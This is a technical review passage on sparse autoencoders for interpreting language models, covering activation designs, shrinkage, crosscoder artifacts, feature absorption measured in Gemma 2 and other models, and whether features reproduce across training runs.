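A TopK SAE keeps only the *K* largest activations, so it needs no penalty on their size. BatchTopK applies that limit across a batch of inputs during training. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes how BatchTopK switches after training to a fixed threshold, estimated from training, so that whether a latent fires doesn't depend on the other inputs in the batch.

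JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. A small change in the threshold usually doesn't affect the output, so the threshold's true gradient is usually zero. Training therefore uses a substitute gradient for values close to the threshold. A Gated SAE whose gate and magnitude calculations use the same encoder direction for each latent is mathematically a JumpReLU SAE, but it learns its thresholds with a different loss.

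*AbsTopK* (2025) shows that ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK each give the exact solution to a small optimization problem that balances closeness to the original values against a sparsity penalty. For ReLU, that penalty is L1. If the penalty is instead a fixed μ for each latent that fires, the loss is lowest when a latent fires at full strength when *s* is above √μ and stays off otherwise.

The table applies each rule to an input with three orthogonal features with strengths 10, 3 and 2. It assumes a correct dictionary and ideal training.

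| Design | What decides whether a latent fires | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 5 | Activation left after shrinkage | 7.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Gated, λ = 5 | Separate gate with an L1 penalty | 10, 3, 0 |
| TopK, *K* = 2 | Rank among the latents | 10, 3, 0 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 2.5 | Learned threshold | 10, 3, 0 |
| Reweighted L1, λ = 5, weight 0.5 | Activation left after a smaller shrinkage | 8.75, 1.75, 0.75 |

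Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs restore the two larger strengths but still miss the weakest feature, so the firing claim remains partly false even without shrinkage.

### Adaptive elastic net SAEs

The last row is a simplified version of the adaptive elastic net SAE, which Chaudhry and colleagues proposed in May 2026. It keeps the L1 penalty but gives each latent its own weight. Training tracks each latent's average activation over all inputs, and the mean for the most active 5% of latents serves as a reference. The weight is the square root of the reference divided by the latent's average, kept between 0.01 and 10. A small penalty on squared activations makes the solution more stable.

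The paper claims that this eliminates shrinkage because the weights of consistently active latents should fall towards the lower limit, but with these settings they can't fall that far. A latent's average must be four times the reference average to halve its penalty and 10,000 times to reach the limit. Latents outside the top 5% can't exceed the reference, so their weights are at least 1, and they shrink at least as much as under a plain L1 penalty with the same λ. A latent that fires at the usual strength but a hundredth as often has ten times the usual penalty.

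The paper's results fit this calculation. On Pythia-70M, with about 128 active latents, the new design scored 0.876 on a shrinkage measure where higher is better, while TopK scored 0.954. Some of the difference may come from the new design's poorer reconstructions, if the measure compares lengths.

The design seems to reduce dead latents. On Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, 39% of its latents were dead at about 128 active latents, compared with 80% for TopK. But Chaudhry and colleagues trained both without the extra loss term that TopK users normally add to revive dead latents. The design's explained variance was lower than TopK's, at 0.469 compared with 0.656.

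### What developers use now

In June 2024, Anthropic compared Gated and TopK SAEs with its own L1 autoencoders. The Gated and TopK SAEs had much lower squared error for the same number of active latents, even though Anthropic had put less effort into tuning them. The team also scored 100 latents by hand without knowing which SAE each came from, and found no discernible difference in interpretability between the SAEs. The raters didn't see the weakest activations, because their patterns would have revealed the type of SAE.

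In a TopK SAE with *K* = 100, dozens of latents fired on more than 10% of tokens and seemed largely uninterpretable. At lower *K*, the frequent latents seemed more interpretable. This made Anthropic reconsider its February 2024 decision to abandon a penalty that levels off for strong activations. That penalty had also produced many frequent latents.

Such a penalty returned in the recipe that Anthropic published in January 2025. The new SAEs use JumpReLU, and the sparsity cost of each latent is

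λ tanh(4 *f*ᵢ‖**d**ᵢ‖)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. The cost is 0.38λ for a latent that adds a vector of length 0.1, 0.96λ for length 0.5, and almost exactly λ for anything longer than 1. It therefore comes close to counting the active latents. Anthropic kept the decoder-norm weighting, which closes the same loophole as in the April 2024 objective.

With λ = 20, one of the values Anthropic suggests, shrinkage practically disappears for an isolated latent at the minimum. But firing adds 20 to the loss, while staying off adds *s*² in squared error, so the latent should fire only if *s* is above about 4.5. With the April 2024 default, the threshold was 2.5. Both recipes scale the data the same way, so at this setting the newer recipe gets strengths right but misses more weak appearances. Anthropic says it didn't test all its choices separately.

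The large collections of ready-made SAEs have also moved away from L1. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) draws on three of them: Gemma Scope, which uses JumpReLU, and Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope, which use TopK.

L1 autoencoders are now used mainly as a baseline. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) trains them on Llama 3.1 8B alongside TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares four types of autoencoder, including L1, on models of up to 8 billion parameters. Results on the public collections therefore can't be treated as results on the April 2024 objective.

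### Latents that seemed to belong to only one model

Researchers have already drawn a wrong conclusion about what a model learned because of a penalty closely related to the April 2024 one. They were using a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE with one dictionary trained on two models at once. The two are usually a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version of it trained further as a chat assistant. Each latent has a single activation *f* for both models but a separate decoder vector for each.

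The crosscoder's L1 penalty on a latent is

λ*f*(‖**d**_base‖ + ‖**d**_chat‖)

If a latent's decoder vector for the base model has a length close to zero, the latent seems to represent something only the chat model has. Lindsey and colleagues, who introduced crosscoders in 2024, used this to sort latents into base-only, shared and chat-only groups. The groups looked cleanly separated, which suggested that the chat-only latents were concepts learned in chat training.

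Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the penalty can create such latents in two ways when both models have the concept.

The first is called complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature is always three times as strong in the chat model as in the base model, with strengths of 6 and 2 in this example, and λ = 5. The penalty lowers each strength by 2.5, but not below zero, leaving 3.5 in the chat model and 0 in the base model. The latent then appears to be specific to the chat model, even though the base model also has the feature.

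Shrinkage causes this false label only because the crosscoder's penalty adds the lengths of the two decoder vectors. An ordinary SAE trained on the two activation vectors joined end to end wouldn't produce this false label. Its penalty would depend on the length of the joined decoder vector, √(‖**d**_base‖² + ‖**d**_chat‖²), and would shrink both parts in proportion, to about 3.6 and 1.2.

The second way is latent decoupling. A shared latent can split into two that activate together at the same strength, one with only a chat vector and one with only a base vector. The reconstruction doesn't change, and neither does the crosscoder's penalty, because it adds the lengths of the two vectors in both cases. The L1 loss is therefore the same for one shared latent as for two that each seem to belong to one model. The penalty on joined vectors would be lower for the shared latent. If both vectors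 have length 1, it would be 1.41λ per unit of activation, compared with 2λ for the pair.

Splitting can even save space in the dictionary. Suppose a concept is sometimes active in both models, sometimes only in the chat model and sometimes only in the base model. An accurate description needs three latents, one for each case. Two latents, one for each model, give the same L1 loss and leave the third free for something else.

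### Testing the chat-only latents

Minder and colleagues detect both problems with a test they call latent scaling. For a supposedly chat-only latent, they find the multiple of its chat vector that best fits some part of the base model's activation vectors. They do the same for the chat model and divide the first multiple by the second. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, while a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both.

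They apply the test to two parts of the data:

- The error ratio uses what the crosscoder fails to reconstruct, leaving out the latent's own contribution. A high value points to complete shrinkage, because the base model's share of the feature has ended up in the error. In the example above it would be 2/6, or 0.33.
- The reconstruction ratio uses the crosscoder's output. A high value points to latent decoupling, because other latents supply the same direction in the base model.

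A latent passes as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

They trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each crosscoder had about 100 active latents. Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents failed the test. Their error ratios went up to about 0.5, and many had reconstruction ratios as high as those of shared latents. Some chat-only latents also had vectors that pointed in exactly the same direction as those of base-only latents, as decoupling predicts.

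The BatchTopK crosscoder had fewer chat-only latents, but most of them passed. BatchTopK doesn't penalize the lengths of the decoder vectors, so it doesn't push them toward zero. It also limits the number of active latents, and a decoupled pair uses two where a shared latent uses one, which favors the shared latent. When Minder and colleagues compared the 3,176 L1 latents with the same number of BatchTopK latents, chosen by how one-sided their decoder lengths were, BatchTopK had more genuinely chat-specific latents at every cut-off they tried.

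To test whether the latents mattered to the chat model's behaviour, they added the latents' chat contributions to the base model's activations, ran the rest of the chat model on the result, and measured how far its predictions were from those of the unaltered chat model. With BatchTopK, the half of the latents with the most one-sided decoder lengths closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens of a response, while the other half closed 6%. With L1, the more one-sided half did no better than the other half, and sometimes did worse.

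But the L1 crosscoder still contained the information. Adding all its latents closed 78% of the gap, about the same as with BatchTopK. When the researchers ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead of decoder length, the best half nearly matched BatchTopK's. So some of the chat-only latents were genuine, but the penalty had made decoder length useless for finding them.

Minder and colleagues saw similar effects in L1 crosscoders that others had trained and in Llama 3 models, but they didn't recheck the models that Lindsey and colleagues had studied. BatchTopK is also biased, toward latents that help reconstruct both models. A version without this bias found more chat-only latents, but more of them were decoupled.

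### Wrong sizes or wrong latents?

In crosscoders, a weighted L1 penalty can change what the latents represent as well as how strongly they fire. But the crosscoder penalty adds two decoder norms, so this doesn't establish whether the same happens in an ordinary SAE. In the best test of that, Rajamanoharan and colleagues corrected the activation sizes in a trained L1 autoencoder without changing its directions.

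*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* describes an experiment that froze the encoder and decoder directions of L1 autoencoders trained on GELU-1L, then learned a new scale and bias for each latent's activation. This removed the shrinkage measured by γ but closed only a small part of the gap in reconstruction quality between L1 and Gated SAEs. The rest of the gap must come from the directions, since the corrected L1 autoencoders otherwise had the same structure as the Gated ones.

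Those could be encoder directions, decoder directions or both. To compare the decoders alone, the researchers discarded the encoders and used a slower search to choose the best latents for each input. Gated dictionaries still did slightly better at most levels of sparsity. But the best L1 dictionary, from an autoencoder with about 99 active latents, was about as good as the best Gated one, from an autoencoder with about 20.

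L1 dictionaries trained with about 10 active latents were worse than those trained with about 100, even when the search could use only 10 latents per input. A strong L1 penalty therefore seems to produce a worse dictionary, and correcting the activations afterwards doesn't repair it. The earlier finding that too low an L0 mixes features together may explain part of this, but not all of it, because a Gated SAE trained with only 20 active latents still learned a dictionary that reconstructs well. Good reconstruction is weak evidence that the dictionary's directions match the model's features.

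The apparent counterevidence from Wright and Sharkey doesn't show that the latents fired on the right inputs. When they let the decoder vectors change during fine-tuning, the average cosine between old and new vectors was 0.983, so the directions hardly moved. But they had frozen the encoder, so each latent kept firing on the same inputs as before, and the small change shows only that the decoder vectors suited those firing patterns.

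Anthropic's replication gives some evidence that the patterns do depend on the penalty. The team counted how many latents fired on more than 1% and more than 0.1% of tokens:

| SAE | L0 | Latents firing on over 1% of tokens | Latents firing on over 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 38 | 13 | 360 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| TopK, *K* = 20 | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| TopK, *K* = 50 | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |

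The L1 and Gated SAEs had almost the same L0, but the Gated one had about 14 times as many latents that fired on more than 0.1% of tokens. Even if the L1 SAE's 13 most common latents fired on every token, the latents above 0.1% could account for at most about 16 of the 38 active on an average token. At least 21,000 rarer latents must have accounted for the rest. Multiplying activations by a constant can't change how often a latent fires, so the L1 SAE wasn't a shrunken copy of the Gated one.

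The preference for rare, specific latents matches what the mathematics predicts for L1. But these were informal runs, and the SAEs differed in more than their penalties. Anthropic cautioned that fixing shrinkage might greatly reduce the squared error without changing the underlying directions. We also can't tell from the frequencies which SAE is closer to the language model's own features, because a general latent and a set of specific ones can both look interpretable.

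## Absorption measured in language models and attempts to reduce it

If an SAE favors rare, specific latents, its general latents may fail to activate on some of the tokens they should cover. Testing this in a language model requires a general concept that researchers can verify on every token, such as whether a word starts with S. Chanin and colleagues measured absorption on first letters and found it in every SAE they tested. Nearly all of those were JumpReLU SAEs, so there is much less direct evidence about the L1 objective.

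### The first-letter task

Gemma 2 2B receives whole tokens instead of letters, but it can usually name the first letter of a word. Chanin and colleagues prompted it with a few examples, such as "mirth has the first letter: M", followed by an unfinished one, such as "dog has the first letter:". To check whether the activation vector at the token "dog" encoded the letter, they trained a linear probe on 80% of the words and tested it on the rest. They used the Gemma Scope SAEs, which have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each, to see if a latent detected the letter.

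For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder template was most similar to the probe. One or two latents usually stood out, and a different selection method gave nearly the same results.

None of the SAEs matched the probe's F1 score. The first-letter latents had high precision but low recall at low L0, and the reverse at high L0. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of 25–50 in layers 0 to 12 and 50–100 in later layers. These ranges don't identify a correct L0, because the best L0 differed between letters. For rare letters such as Z, the best value was the lowest L0 available.

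The researchers also tried to change the model's answer by setting the latent for the true first letter to zero and raising the latent for a random letter to its usual level. In the best SAEs, at layers 7 to 9, this often worked, but the averages hid large differences between tokens. Some switched completely and others didn't change at all, as we would expect if other latents carry the letter for some words.

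### The word "short"

In one SAE at layer 3, with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 seems to mean "starts with S" and has an F1 score of 0.81. In a sample prompt full of S words, it fired on every one except "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", fired instead.

Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510 on "short", so the two add similar amounts of the "starts with S" direction.

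To test whether the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues ablated each active latent in turn, meaning they set it to zero. They measured how far the correct letter's logit (the raw score that a model turns into a probability) fell relative to the average logit of the other 25 letters. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back in so that inserting the SAE didn't itself change the output. Ablating latent 1085 lowered the relative logit by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5.

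They then removed the part of latent 1085 that points along the probe direction and repeated the test. The latent no longer had a significant effect, so for this task later layers were using its "starts with S" component and not the rest of it. This counts against the use claim for latent 1085, because the model appears to use "starts with S" as a separate direction, while the SAE has stored it inside a latent for one word.

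### From one word to a rate

The absorption rate measures how often this happens. Chanin and colleagues calculate it for each letter as follows.

1. Find the letter's main latents. A sparse probe, which may use only a few latents, starts with the best one and adds others as long as each raises its F1 score by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the tokens that the ordinary linear probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
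3. Estimate the effect of ablating each latent on these tokens. They use integrated gradients, a faster approximation to ablating the latents one at a time.
4. Count a token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next.
5. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number that the linear probe classified correctly.

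The first step avoids counting harmless feature splitting as absorption. In one layer 0 SAE, for example, one latent fires on tokens starting with lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with capital "L". Together they cover the letter, and each is easy to interpret.

Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples. They say the result would be similar for any F1 threshold from 0.01 to 0.05, any cosine threshold between 0 and 0.05, and any lead from 0.5 to 3.0. The cosine test is very lenient, since a random direction in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space would pass it about one time in nine. Whether a case counts as absorption therefore depends mainly on the ablation test.

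Across the Gemma Scope SAEs, the absorption rate was higher in wider dictionaries and at lower L0. It had no obvious pattern by layer and varied widely between letters. *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, a self-published replication by kubadvorak, found a rate of 12.7% at an L0 of 22 and 1.0% at an L0 of 445, using layer-12 SAEs with 16,000 latents.

The effect of width fits the theory, since a wider dictionary has more specific latents that can absorb a general one. The effect of L0 is harder to explain, because in a strict hierarchy absorption lowers the loss however weak the sparsity penalty is. General latents in SAEs with a high L0 may fire weakly on these tokens instead of staying inactive, and the absorption rate doesn't count weak firing as absorption.

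The metric also misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed direction, so Chanin and colleagues consider its results an underestimate. It can't measure absorption after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because at around layer 18 the model copies the letter from the word's position to the end of the prompt, where it answers. Ablating a latent at the word's position then has little effect, even if absorption is still occurring.

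### Measuring absorption without ablation

Chanin and colleagues suggest an alternative that works at every layer. It replaces the ablation test with a measurement of how much each latent adds along the probe direction. SAEBench, a widely used suite of tests for SAEs, adopted a metric of this kind. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, use it to report two scores:

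- Full absorption is the share of tokens on which all the main latents are silent and a single other latent supplies at least 40% of the activation vector's component along the probe direction.
- Mean absorption also includes partial cases. If the main latents supply too little of that component, it measures how much up to three other latents contribute, provided they supply at least 40% between them.

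Suppose an activation vector has a component of 10 along the probe direction. The main latent supplies 5, and two other latents, both well aligned with the probe, together supply 4.5. This raises mean absorption but not full absorption.

The projection metric is faster than ablation and doesn't need a prompt that makes the model use the concept, but it doesn't show that the model uses what the absorbing latent supplies.

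### The evidence for L1 autoencoders

Chanin and colleagues tested only JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B in the first version of their paper, from September 2024. Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty for these SAEs too, so finding it there supports the general theory but doesn't test the L1 penalty.

Chanin and colleagues later trained L1 SAEs on the first eight layers of two small open models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, training each on 500 million tokens with an L1 coefficient of 2.5. The Qwen SAEs had an L0 of 25–50 and explained 77–83% of the variance, while the Llama SAEs had an L0 of 27–110 and explained 74–89%. Absorption occurred in both sets and in TopK SAEs trained on the Llama model. Chanin and colleagues plot the absorption rates by layer but don't give the numbers. They say limited computing power kept the number of these SAEs small, but they don't consider this a significant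 drawback because they only wanted to show that absorption occurs in all SAE architectures.

Dalili and Mahdavi report absorption for another L1 autoencoder, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 285, which other researchers had trained on layer 8 of Mistral-7B, a larger open model. On first letters, its full absorption was 17.0% and its mean absorption was 66.1%. The full absorption figure means that on about one in six of the tokens that the probe classified correctly, the main latents were inactive and another latent supplied much of the letter's direction.

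Neither paper specifies whether these autoencoders used unit-length decoder vectors or the decoder-norm-weighted penalty. The two have the same minima, so the results are relevant to the April 2024 objective either way. The results show that L1 autoencoders absorb first-letter features in practice, but not whether they absorb more or less than other designs trained the same way.

### Beyond first letters

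"Starts with S" is an unusual concept because each token either has the property or doesn't, and any latent for a particular word could absorb it. It's less clear how common absorption is for concepts related more to meaning or grammar.

kubadvorak tested both versions of the metric on whether a token is capitalized. By the projection metric, a single latent dominated on 12% of the 130 tokens tested, compared with 3% for random directions and 53% for spelling. The ablation metric found no absorption at all, in 727 candidate tokens on Gemma 2 2B and 273 on the larger Gemma 2 9B.

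The larger model identified capitalization with 91% accuracy, so it could do the task. When the model's spelling accuracy was reduced to about the same level, the ablation metric still detected absorption on 1.7–3.5% of tokens. Even at the lower rate, the chance of finding none in 273 tokens would be only about 1%.

In theory, we would expect absorption here, since a latent for a capitalized word could absorb "capitalized" just as a latent for "short" absorbs "starts with S". kubadvorak suggests that the SAE spreads capitalization over several latents, which the ablation metric would miss. The model may also lack a single feature for capitalization. The audit covers only one well-tested property and one family of JumpReLU SAEs, so it doesn't show which metric is right in general. But it does show that the projection metric can indicate absorption that has no counterpart in the model's behaviour.

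Dalili and Mahdavi extended the projection metric from spelling prompts to natural text, using ten families of concepts: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. The general concept was the family, such as "weekday", and the specific concepts were its members. They trained four types of SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, each with 24,576 decoder directions. The table gives mean absorption, averaged over three training runs.

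| Design | Letters, L0 = 60 | Letters, L0 = 120 | Letters, L0 = 240 | Families, L0 = 60 | Families, L0 = 120 | Families, L0 = 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 11.6% | 21.7% | 23.1% | 49.2% | 52.7% | 54.3% |
| BatchTopK | 9.1% | 25.3% | 32.4% | 48.8% | 55.2% | 65.9% |
| Matryoshka | 17.9% | 37.5% | 52.1% | 32.0% | 46.4% | 59.4% |
| Subspace | 10.7% | 11.3% | 21.5% | 5.5% | 23.9% | 45.7% |

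Absorption was higher for families than for letters in almost every setting. The metric includes no ablation test, so these rates may overstate how often the model uses the absorbing latents. The rates also varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points for TopK on families at an L0 of 120.

As L0 increased, absorption rose in this experiment but fell in the Gemma Scope SAEs. Counting partial cases can't fully explain this difference, because full absorption of letters also rose for BatchTopK, from 14.8% to 28.1%. The two studies differ in their language model, SAE design and metric. Until someone varies these factors separately, we can't assume that raising L0, for example by lowering λ, would reduce absorption in an L1 autoencoder.

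### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs are designed to prevent absorption by training the general latents to reconstruct the input without the more specific ones. Their dictionaries are nested. The smallest might contain 1,000 latents, the next the same 1,000 plus 3,000 more, and so on. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the input alone, and the training loss adds up their reconstruction errors.

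Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only a parent latent and the full one also contains a child latent. The two features have strength 1 and lie at right angles. When both are present, an absorbed parent latent doesn't fire, so the small dictionary reconstructs nothing and has an error of 2. With the true directions, the parent latent fires and the error is 1. Before shrinkage, full absorption lowers the L1 penalty by 0.586λ, which outweighs the extra error only if λ is above 1.7. With shrinkage included, the reduction in the penalty never outweighs the extra error.

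By this calculation, tilting the child latent slightly toward the parent still lowers the loss. For small λ, the child latent takes over about λ/2 of the parent's strength, whereas in an ordinary L1 autoencoder it takes over all of it.

This protection doesn't apply if the parent and child latents are both in the smallest dictionary. The parent can then stay inactive without making any reconstruction worse, and absorption lowers the loss as before.

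However, nesting increases hedging, because the smallest dictionary is itself a narrow SAE. In the earlier one-latent example, the latent's child component was 0.24 times its parent component. Adding a second dictionary that contains both latents halves this ratio to about 0.12, if there is no sparsity penalty or decoder constant. In a full-width SAE without nesting, the parent latent would have no such child component.

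The measured benefits of Matryoshka SAEs are inconsistent. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, cite SAEBench results on Gemma 2 2B in which Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than other designs, with competitive reconstruction. In Dalili and Mahdavi's tests on GPT-2, Matryoshka SAEs had the most absorption on letters in all three settings shown above, although they did better than TopK and BatchTopK on families at the two lower L0s. First-letter latents may have ended up in the same dictionaries as the latents for individual words, but neither study tests this.

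Martin-Linares and Ling tried to make the general latents more stable by retraining around the most useful ones:

1. Train a Matryoshka SAE and score the latents in its smallest dictionary by how much they contribute to the language model's predictions.
2. Keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score.
3. Copy only their encoder templates into a new SAE, freeze them, and train everything else from scratch.

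After seven rounds, they kept the 197 latents that survived both of the last two selections. New SAEs built around these templates had less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs. But at the lowest L0s, the latents' automated interpretability scores dropped sharply. The repeated training also takes a lot of compute, though the 197 templates can be reused with no extra compute. All of these SAEs used BatchTopK, so it's unclear how much the method would help an L1 autoencoder.

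### Penalties on overlap, trees and step-by-step encoders

Another approach is to penalise overlap between decoder directions. An absorbed child latent has a cosine of 0.71 with its parent when their true directions are at right angles, so an orthogonality penalty raises the loss of this solution. Suppose the loss adds μ times the squared cosine between the two latents. For a child feature present on 5% of inputs, with λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.1, the child latent would take over only about 11% of the parent's strength, before shrinkage. A larger μ would reduce this share further but not to zero, because tilting the child latent slightly toward the parent raises the squared cosine very little but reduces the L1 penalty noticeably.

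Such a penalty discourages overlap between decoder directions whether it comes from absorption or from true features that overlap. If a model stores "dog" and "animal" at 60° to each other, the penalty pushes their decoder directions more than 60° apart. The SAE then fits the activation vectors less well, and the claim that decoder directions match the true ones becomes false because of the penalty rather than absorption.

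Chanin and colleagues suggest hierarchical sparse coding as another possible solution. Martin-Linares and Ling compare their own method with tree-structured versions of this older one, in which a child latent can be active only if its parent is too. This constraint would force the "starts with S" latent to fire on "short".

But an L1 autoencoder could follow the rule and still absorb the parent almost completely. The parent latent could fire at 0.001, adding very little to the L1 penalty, while the child latent supplied nearly all of the parent's direction. The rule is more useful when the number of active latents is limited, because a weakly firing parent still counts toward the limit, so absorption doesn't free a place for another latent. However, every specific latent then uses up additional places for its ancestors. A tree also allows each latent only one parent, but "short" is both an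 adjective and a word that starts with S.

Matching pursuit changes the encoder instead, selecting latents one at a time. If the dictionary has the true directions, subtracting the parent leaves only the child feature, which is then easier to detect. But if the dictionary also has a latent that merges parent and child, that latent matches the input better than either true direction does, so the encoder selects it first and no residual remains.

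A better encoder therefore doesn't remove the incentive to learn merged latents. This is consistent with results on SynthSAEBench, where Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but recover the true features poorly.

### Latents with several dimensions

All these methods assume that each feature has one direction. Dalili and Mahdavi argue that part of the problem comes from features with several dimensions, such as the months of the year, which Mistral-7B arranges in a ring. An ordinary SAE can represent a ring only by using separate latents for different parts of it.

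They prove that an L1 penalty encourages this even when two latents would be enough. Suppose the ring lies in a plane and the dictionary has two perpendicular directions in that plane. At a point halfway between them, shrinkage leaves each activation λ/2 too low. The missing part of the vector has a dot product of 0.71λ with the diagonal direction. An unused latent stays off only if this dot product is at most λ/2, so adding a latent along the diagonal lowers the loss, as does adding one along any other direction in the plane. This fits Dorrell's result that, with enough latents, the L1 minimum has one for every direction in the data.

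The proof assumes that an ideal encoder chooses the activations, which may be negative. Dalili and Mahdavi note that the proof doesn't apply to TopK, but they found a similar problem in TopK SAEs trained on synthetic features with up to 16 dimensions. When they reduced L0 from 64 to 32, the number of latents that accounted for most of a 16-dimensional feature's reconstruction rose from about 32 to 647, and the explained variance for that feature fell from 93% to 47%.

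Their subspace SAE groups the decoder directions. The version in the table has 4,096 groups of six, with 20 groups active on each input, so L0 is 120. A group is active if its six encoder outputs, taken together, are large enough. The sparsity constraint doesn't limit how many of an active group's six directions contribute, but an additional penalty discourages the use of unnecessary dimensions.

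A group could in principle hold both a parent and its children, so that detecting "weekday" doesn't depend on which day it is. At an L0 of 120, the grouped design had a mean absorption of 23.9% on families, compared with 46.4% for the best ordinary design. Its advantage on letters was less consistent, and BatchTopK did slightly better at an L0 of 60.

Some of the advantage may come from how the designs were compared. For families, the metric treats a whole group as one unit, and a group can respond along six directions while a single latent has only one. Reducing the group size from six to two raised mean family absorption from 23.9% to 43.4%. The subspace SAEs were also trained on normalised activations, with a learning rate that increased gradually at the start, while the other designs had neither.

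A fairer test limited each design to at most six decoder directions and used a classifier to identify the family member, such as which weekday the text mentioned. The subspace SAE reached 86.2% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the best ordinary design. The group therefore keeps information that the chosen ordinary latents lose, but this test doesn't show whether the group's subspace matches the model's own.

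The subspace SAE reconstructs activations less well than ordinary designs do. When its reconstructions replaced the activation vectors, GPT-2 kept 98.7% of its predictive performance, on a scale where removing the vectors scores 0%. The ordinary designs kept 99.6–99.7%, so the subspace SAE lost at least three times as much. Its groups were also harder to describe in words. Automated descriptions predicted when a group would be active with 83.2% accuracy, compared with 86.3–88.4% for ordinary latents. Someone who finds an interesting group still has to work out what its six dimensions mean.

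### Is absorption an error?

Absorption is arguably an efficient code. "Short" always starts with S, so listing both facts is redundant. An absorbed SAE can reconstruct its inputs perfectly with fewer latents, and the parent's direction is still in the dictionary. *looking for feature absorption automatically*, a LessWrong post, treats absorption as a reparametrisation of the same features. It proposes detecting absorption by how the latents affect a second SAE, possibly one trained on the same layer from a different random start.

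In simple cases, a parent feature's strength is easy to recover by adding what the parent and child latents contribute along the parent's direction. In one of the toy experiments described earlier, the parent had a strength of 1.00, but its latent fired at only 0.22 and the child latent supplied the other 0.78. The same approach would identify "short" as a word starting with S in Gemma 2 2B, because latent 1085 supplies about as much of the S direction as latent 6510 usually does.

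Absorption changes the encoder and decoder differently, so the weights also contain clues about which latents to combine. Chanin and colleagues suggest using this asymmetry to recover hierarchies, but warn that it can have other causes. They are also hopeful about meta-SAEs, which are SAEs trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. One meta-SAE broke down a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

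If these methods work, absorption damages the direction claim less than the firing claim, because the SAE has found the parent's direction without labels even though the parent latent is an unreliable detector. But adding up every latent's contribution along that direction amounts to using a linear probe on the reconstruction, which brings back the interference from unrelated features that a sparse latent is supposed to filter out. To avoid this interference, a user has to know which latents are children, and these can differ between SAEs trained on the same model.

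The risk from absorption is greatest when nobody knows it has occurred. Chanin and colleagues give the example of a latent that seems to track deceptive behaviour. If other latents absorb some kinds of deception, it does not fire on them, and the gap cannot be seen in the examples on which it does fire. Researchers found such gaps for first letters because they had labels for every token, but no such labels exist for many of the concepts that people hope to find with SAEs.

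## Whether retraining finds the same features

Unlike finding the gaps in a latent, comparing two SAE training runs doesn't require labels. If SAEs find the language model's own units, training again from a different random start or on more data should return the same ones. A larger dictionary should keep them and add others. When runs disagree, at least one has missed or distorted something, though SAEs with too few latents might disagree only because each found a different correct subset.

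Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because runs trained with the same objective share its biases. For example, two SAEs that absorb the same features would match closely, and both would be wrong.

### How researchers match two dictionaries

Latents have no fixed order, so researchers first have to pair them up between runs. They can match each latent to the one in the other run with the most similar decoder direction, even if several latents share a match. Or they can use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) that the two methods agreed on nearly all matches.

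The threshold for calling a pair a match has more influence. A common choice is a cosine similarity of 0.7, an angle of about 45°. This is high enough to rule out coincidence, since the closest of 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.15. But if one run absorbed the parent and another didn't, their latents could still count as the same. In the earlier right-angle case, an absorbed child latent's decoder direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the true one, and so does the parent latent's encoder template.

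A stricter criterion can greatly reduce the share of latents that count as matched. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares BatchTopK autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B activations from 5 million and 500 million tokens. Matching by encoder and matching by decoder picked the same counterpart for 67% of latents, but only 2.2% of latents also had both cosines above 0.7.

Similar directions don't guarantee similar behaviour either. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two latents can have identical decoder directions and never fire together, or have perpendicular directions and fire in perfect proportion, even in SAEs that reconstruct their inputs exactly. A third way to compare latents is to measure how the model's output changes when each is set to zero. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder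 Seeds* (2026) applies such a test to DINOv2, an image model, and reports that the share of matched latents passing it rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

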